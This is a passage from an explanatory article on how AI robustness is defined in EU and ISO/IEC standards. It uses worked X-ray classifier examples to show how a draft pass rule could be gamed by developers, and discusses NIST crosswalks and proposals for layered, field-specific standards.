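To make up time, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) plan to skip the formal vote on a draft if its public enquiry has a positive outcome. They will deal with the comments from the enquiry in the next version. They call this change to their normal procedure exceptional and temporary. A national body could therefore point out a flaw in the definition of robustness, and the first edition could still contain it.

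Outsiders also find it hard to see how the committee reaches its decisions. In 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission did too little to make the process transparent. It wanted the public to know which organisations the experts work for, and to be able to read the committee's minutes and working documents. In a decision of 25 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She still suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, news release, 27 November 2026).

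### General-purpose models: rules about the quality of the test

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models. If a model is capable enough to pose "systemic risk", Article 55 requires its provider to evaluate it, reduce the risks and protect it with adequate cybersecurity. Article 55 has no robustness requirement like the one in Article 15.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Its safety and security chapter calls for companies to evaluate such models with scientific rigour, which covers internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. All three are qualities of an evaluation and the conclusions people draw from it. Reproducibility, or whether others can get the same result, is close to measurement reliability.

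Article 15 sets requirements for the system and leaves the quality of the evidence largely to standards and the Act's other articles. Under the code, a company that finds a serious weakness by a sound method has met the demand for rigour, though it must then deal with the weakness. The code does use "robust" for the model's safeguards, which must withstand attempts to break them, for example by persuading the model to ignore its restrictions. Researchers use the word in this sense too, but Article 15 covers such attacks under cybersecurity.

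The code also has less legal force than a harmonised standard. European Parliament Research notes that only a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity, although the Commission presents the code as a comparable tool for compliance. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested a harmonised standard for general-purpose models.

Both sets of rules can affect one product. If a recruitment firm builds its ranking system on a large language model, the model's developer may have excellent evidence, under the code, about whether the model helps people make weapons. The recruitment firm will still have to test for itself whether the system ranks applicants correctly when their CVs contain typing errors, because the developer's evidence has almost no bearing on that.

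## What goes wrong when a standard adopts one definition?

The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 turns its definition of robustness into a pass rule. A tester measures a system's performance in expected and unexpected conditions. The system counts as robust for the property being tested if its performance drops by less than a threshold, which the organisation must set before the assessment. The draft has similar rules for the share of test cases that fail and for the estimated probability that a system violates a robustness property. Voting on the draft closed on 28 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC, but the wording could still change before publication.

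### Only the worst classifier passes

Suppose an organisation sets a threshold of 5 percentage points and applies the rule to the three X-ray classifiers compared earlier.

| Classifier | Accuracy in expected conditions | Accuracy in changed conditions | Drop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 75% | 20 points | Fail |
| B | 80% | 74% | 6 points | Fail |
| C | 60% | 59% | 1 point | Pass |

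C passes even though it is the least accurate in both conditions. The rule also gives developers bad incentives. B's developer could pass by lowering the classifier's accuracy on ordinary patients to 78%, since the fall to 74% in changed conditions would then be only 4 points. C would lose its pass if its developer improved it to 70% in expected conditions and 64% in changed ones.

Adhikarla and colleagues separate robustness from performance, so they would not see C's pass as a mistake. Their usage may suit a researcher who wants to know whether a training method prevents deterioration. But a pass mark affects whether people use a system, and a hospital needs more than consistency from a classifier.

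The pass rule doesn't include a minimum level of performance. The usual reply is that nobody should test a poor system for robustness. Tamponi and colleagues assume that testers start with a fully trained system whose performance under standard conditions is established, and ISO/IEC describes robustness as building on "an existing property of performance". These conditions exclude C only if somebody has set a minimum, because C's performance is established in the sense that somebody has measured it at 60%.

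Adding a minimum accuracy for expected conditions helps, but the standard can still favour the wrong system. Suppose accuracy must be at least 80% in expected conditions and fall by less than 5 points in changed conditions. Every system that passes is then more than 75% accurate in changed conditions. But a classifier that scores 80% and 75.5% passes, while A, which scores 95% and 75%, fails. Most hospitals would prefer A, which is 15 points better on ordinary patients and half a point worse on the others.

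A better remedy is to set a minimum accuracy for the changed conditions. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that must keep a specified minimum accuracy when images contain noise of a stated severity. With a minimum of 70%, A and B pass and C fails, and a developer gains nothing by lowering accuracy on ordinary patients. Testers should still report the drop in accuracy, because A's 20-point drop warns a hospital that the advertised 95% may not apply there and that a bigger change could reduce accuracy further.

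The minimum also has to use the right measure. On the Indiana X-rays, a program that always answered "no pneumonia" would easily exceed 70% accuracy, but it would fail any minimum for sensitivity. The draft requires metrics that suit the task, but its section on uncertainty treats more confident predictions as a sign of greater robustness. A program that gave every answer with complete confidence would therefore score very well, even if it was often wrong.

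### Passing by chance

The draft's rule compares the measured drop with the threshold, and the measured drop depends partly on which patients happen to be in the test. B's true drop is 6 points, so it should fail. But if testers use 1,000 separate patients in each condition, B has about a 30% chance of a measured drop below 5 points. With 200 patients the chance is about 40%, and with 10,000 it is about 5%. A system slightly over the limit is therefore more likely to pass if its developer uses a small test.

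Repeating the test makes this worse. If the developer leaves B unchanged and tests it on five fresh sets of 1,000 patients per condition, the chance of at least one pass is about 83%.

A standard could require the developer to report every attempt and to show with 95% confidence that the true drop is below the threshold. With 1,000 patients in each condition, a classifier about as accurate as B would then pass only if its measured drop were less than about 2 points.

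### Narrowing the domain until the system passes

The organisation seeking to pass also declares the intended domain, lists the perturbations and sets the threshold. The hospital classifier in the earlier example lost 1, 2 and 6 points of accuracy on three new scanners. With a maximum allowed drop of 3 points, it fails because of the third scanner.

The developer could make the classifier pass without changing it. The simplest way is to leave the third scanner out of the intended domain. The developer could also keep that scanner but pool the results. If the third scanner supplies 10% of the test images and the other two supply 45% each, the average drop is 1.95 points. Or the developer could set a separate 7-point threshold for the third scanner, since the draft allows different thresholds for different parts of the domain.

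ISO/IEC puts some limits on this by requiring organisations to document the domain and justify their thresholds and any division of the test data into regions. But the draft also lets them adjust some domain definitions during development "to better reflect the development of the system", and wait until then to set the threshold, based on a first evaluation of the system's performance. By that stage the developer may know which scanner causes problems.

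The guide from AESIA, the Spanish supervisor, gives providers similar freedom. In its example of a system that recommends employees for promotion, the provider's own design team sets the thresholds, then repeats the process until the system reaches the desired robustness.

The best defence of this approach is that a narrow domain can be an honest account of where a system works. If the classifier works badly with one scanner, the developer should exclude that scanner openly, so that hospitals can see whether their own equipment is covered. An outside tester can also repeat a test on two named scanners, but nobody can check a claim about "any circumstances". The draft's test on Austrian German gives users similar information.

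This defence works only if buyers learn about the exclusion and the reason for it. "Do not use with the third scanner, where accuracy fell by 6 points" warns them, whereas "Tested on two scanners" could mean that nobody tried the third. Owotogbe and colleagues want the scope of an audit to include "justified exclusions", and a justification should show whether the developer excluded a condition because it won't occur or because the system failed under it. AESIA also asks providers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse when they analyse robustness. If many hospitals own the third scanner, somebody will probably use the classifier with it, so the provider should test that combination even if it is outside the declared domain.

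As another safeguard, the draft requires organisations to regularly collect data after launch that represent how people actually use the system, and to check them against the original thresholds. If hospitals used the excluded scanner anyway, this monitoring should reveal the problem, but only after some patients had received wrong results. With little extra work for developers, the draft could also require a dated record of every change to the domain, with any test results the developer already had.

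### A definition also decides which failures testers look for

Most of the tests in ISO/IEC 24029-3 change a neural network's inputs. The draft also recommends checking whether new hardware or lower numerical precision affects robustness, and it allows for systems that hand control to an operator. That scope is reasonable for one technical document but too narrow to cover everything people expect from a "robust" system.

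Suppose an airline used the draft as its only guide to testing an agent that pays refunds. The agent calls a payment tool, which makes the payment but fails to return a confirmation. The agent tries again, and the customer gets two refunds. The airline could add typing errors to thousands of customer requests without discovering this problem. To find it, a tester would have to make the tool fail, as Rabanser and colleagues did in their study of agents.

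The draft does cover networks that keep learning after launch. It requires organisations to test the updated network on both the old and the new data, which should show whether it has got worse at cases it used to handle. These tests could still miss the feedback loop in the recruitment example if both test sets came from the company's biased records.

The draft doesn't cover a decision tree that a bank uses to assess loans, although the tree's predictions could also get worse if the kinds of people who apply changed. Tamponi and colleagues criticise robustness standards for dealing almost exclusively with neural networks and treating them as if they were all alike. The basic idea of robustness doesn't require this restriction. AESIA, for example, also applies stability, one of the properties in the ISO/IEC series, to decision trees and rule-based systems.

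Specialists can also overlook a whole category of failure. Owotogbe and colleagues derived 43 requirements for auditing robustness from a review of 74 studies. They then surveyed 128 practitioners, two of whom pointed out that the list didn't properly cover the outside models, data and services that a system depends on. The researchers added a 44th requirement to cover these dependencies, and found support for it when they returned to the studies they had already read. Any fixed list of tests is likely to have similar gaps, so a standard needs a way to add tests.

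### Reading a certificate under another definition

ISO (2023) describes the published standard on formal methods as a methodology to "prove robustness properties". Suppose a developer uses it to prove that changing the brightness by up to 2% doesn't alter a classifier's answer for 980 of 1,000 X-rays from one hospital. The classifier is certified as "robust", and a second hospital with a different scanner takes this to mean that it will work there.

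The proof doesn't cover the second hospital's images or show that the answers at the first hospital were correct. AESIA explains that such guarantees apply only to the tested sample, and it recommends making the local tests as extensive as possible. More tests at the first hospital would give a better estimate of how often the property holds there but would reveal very little about the second.

This kind of mistake is easier to make when companies reuse evidence across frameworks. NIST helps them do this by publishing crosswalks, tables that match the parts of one framework with those of another. NIST's *Crosswalk* to several policy documents, a draft from January 2023, puts "valid and reliable" in the same row as "robustness" from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. The row also contains robustness and accuracy from the EU AI Act, then still a proposal.

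The developer's brightness proof is evidence of robustness under an ISO/IEC standard. NIST includes robustness under "valid and reliable", so the developer could cite the proof under that heading. The crosswalk maps that heading to both robustness and accuracy under the EU proposal. A careless reader could then treat a proof about brightness as evidence of accuracy, even though every statement was true.

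Other crosswalks match a requirement with a company's procedures. In its framework, NIST asks organisations to demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable, and to document the limits of its generalisability. The crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on how organisations manage AI, matches this requirement with controls on verification and validation, deployment and documentation. A company could have all these procedures without having tested its classifier at a second hospital.

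The crosswalk between the NIST framework and AI Verify, a testing framework from Singapore, mostly consists of item numbers. NIST (2023) matches its broad instruction to evaluate systems for trustworthy characteristics with many numbered groups of items, including four on robustness, but the table doesn't define robustness. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework*, the mapping shows users how adopting one framework can help them meet the other's criteria. The AI Verify Foundation expects a later mapping, on generative AI, to make it easier for businesses to meet their obligations in both countries.

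A crosswalk can save a company time in finding where its evidence might be relevant, but it does not show whether that evidence is sufficient. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page cautions that a listing does not imply that either document fully covers the other. NIST requires a listed crosswalk to reflect NIST's framework accurately, but states no such requirement for the other document.

NIST's *Crosswalk 1* prints its definitions beside those in Japan's AI guidelines for business. NIST uses the engineering definition of reliability, while in the Japanese guidelines reliability means that the AI works satisfactorily for the requirements, including the accuracy of its output. A one-day accuracy test might satisfy the Japanese definition, but it couldn't show that a system will run for a year without failure. In another crosswalk that NIST lists, the authors state that the two accounts of trustworthiness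 do not align exactly, and they leave a dash where a term has no counterpart.

Certificates could be just as explicit. The one for the brightness proof might read: "The answer does not change on 980 of 1,000 X-rays from one hospital when brightness changes by up to 2%. Accuracy at other hospitals was not tested." That is still short, and a hospital would be much less likely to misread it.

### Has the choice of definition ever changed a verdict?

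There seems to be no published case of an official assessment in which a system passed under one definition of robustness and failed under another. The evidence for these problems comes from the wording of the rules and from worked examples. The two medical classifiers that Tamponi and colleagues compare are not such a case, because they underwent different kinds of test and neither underwent both.

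Real models can behave like C. Hendrycks and colleagues tested an attack-trained network that would pass the draft's rule with a threshold of 50 points, while the standard network would fail. Yet the attack-trained network made more errors on both ordinary pictures and renditions.

Nobody was certifying those networks, so the result shows that the problem is possible but not how common it would be. Companies also have little reason to publish failed assessments. An auditor could investigate this with fairly little work by applying a different rule to systems it has already tested and counting how many verdicts change. It should already have most of the necessary scores.

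### The cost of a definition that is too general

If a standards committee avoided choosing a bad rule by choosing none, buyers couldn't compare providers' claims. A standard that asked only that systems maintain their performance "under a variety of circumstances" would let each provider pick its own test. A's developer could cite the highest accuracy in changed conditions, B's the best effective robustness, and C's the smallest drop in accuracy, and all three could call their classifiers robust.

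Tamponi and colleagues expect general standards to cause "superficial compliance", in which providers satisfy the wording without dealing with the risks. The European Commission's research centre wants a small number of general standards that are still prescriptive and clear enough for particular uses, but Tamponi and colleagues doubt that this is feasible. The Commission's formal request is more practical, asking for at least a range of technical options and guidance on how to apply them.

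A specific rule at least has visible faults. Anyone can work out that C passes the draft's rule, and a committee can correct it. When every provider chooses its own test, a bad choice may be buried in a long technical file. But a bad rule also does more damage once it has legal force, because it gives systems like C a presumption of conformity while the provider of A has to argue its case. (ISO/IEC 24029-3 would have this effect in the EU only if a harmonised European standard adopted its rule.)

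The draft has some of both faults. It is specific about the performance drop, which is a poor pass mark, but it lets the organisation that wants to pass choose the domain, the perturbations and the threshold.

### A layered alternative

Tamponi and colleagues propose dividing the work between several layers. General standards would set out shared principles and terms. Standards for particular fields would identify the relevant risks at each stage of a system's life and list perturbations with their causes and possible remedies. The European standards organisations would maintain a public repository of recommended methods, benchmarks and their known limitations. Providers could propose new methods and share their experience there.

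The repository would also cover regulatory sandboxes, where providers can test a system in a controlled setting under an authority's supervision. Tamponi and colleagues want the sandboxes to be specific to each field too.

For the X-ray classifier, the general standard could require every claim to name its measure, domain, perturbations and limit. A radiology standard could then list the changes that every provider has to test, such as portable scanners and hospitals with different rates of pneumonia, and set a minimum sensitivity for each. Tamponi and colleagues don't propose this minimum, but it would fit easily into their scheme. The repository would point to suitable test images. The provider could still exclude portable scanners, but it would have to disclose that it had done so.

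Owotogbe and colleagues reached a similar combination by a different method. Their requirements include a shared vocabulary and standard metrics where these exist, along with perturbations and thresholds that suit the field. The practitioners they surveyed agreed with the requirements in about 81% of their ratings. This evidence is encouraging but limited, since only 143 of the 1,720 people invited responded, and those who did may care more about robustness than most. Nobody has yet tried the requirements in a real audit, so the survey can't show that they would catch more failures.

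Cost is one objection to the layered scheme. Suppose a radiology standard listed ten kinds of change, each at three levels of severity. That makes 30 single conditions and 405 combinations of two different kinds. The ISO/IEC draft already requires tests of "meaningful combinations", so somebody would have to choose which ones to test. Software can apply blur or noise to existing images cheaply, but images from a new hospital need new labels from radiologists. Large companies could afford this more easily than small ones, although shared test sets would help.

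Delay may be the more serious problem. When Tamponi and colleagues wrote their proposal in 2025, they expected the general European standards to be complete by early 2026. DIN says the separate project on robustness starts in August 2026. Standards for medicine, recruitment and other fields would take longer still. The repository could be updated much faster as the technology changes, but its contents would be only informative, so following them would not give a provider the legal benefit of a harmonised standard.

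Repositories also need constant maintenance. Tamponi and colleagues suggest starting from an OECD catalogue of tools and metrics, but they say the catalogue is out of date. If providers supply most of the methods, they may also favour tests that their own systems pass, so someone independent should review the proposals.

Another worry is that each field will develop its own version of robustness. Tamponi and colleagues answer that this won't happen as long as each field's standards build on the general ones. That should keep the terms consistent, but a company that sells one speech recogniser to hospitals and call centres would still face two lists of tests. Some of the extra testing is justified, because a misheard drug name is more dangerous than a misheard seat number. The company should be able to reuse results where the lists overlap.

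The lists could also become too narrow. Tamponi and colleagues call for an exhaustive list of perturbations in each field, but accept that identifying every risk is unrealistic. If providers tested only what was on the list, they would miss any perturbation that nobody had thought to include. It would be safer to treat the list as a minimum and add to it when systems fail in use. The ISO/IEC draft already describes collecting data on such failures to find unknown kinds of perturbation.

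The committee could fix several of the draft's problems without a new system of standards. It could amend the existing document to add a minimum score for changed conditions, an allowance for sampling error and a record of changes to the domain. Sector experts would still have to decide what the minimum should be for a pneumonia classifier or a recruitment system, but until then a provider would at least have to state a minimum.
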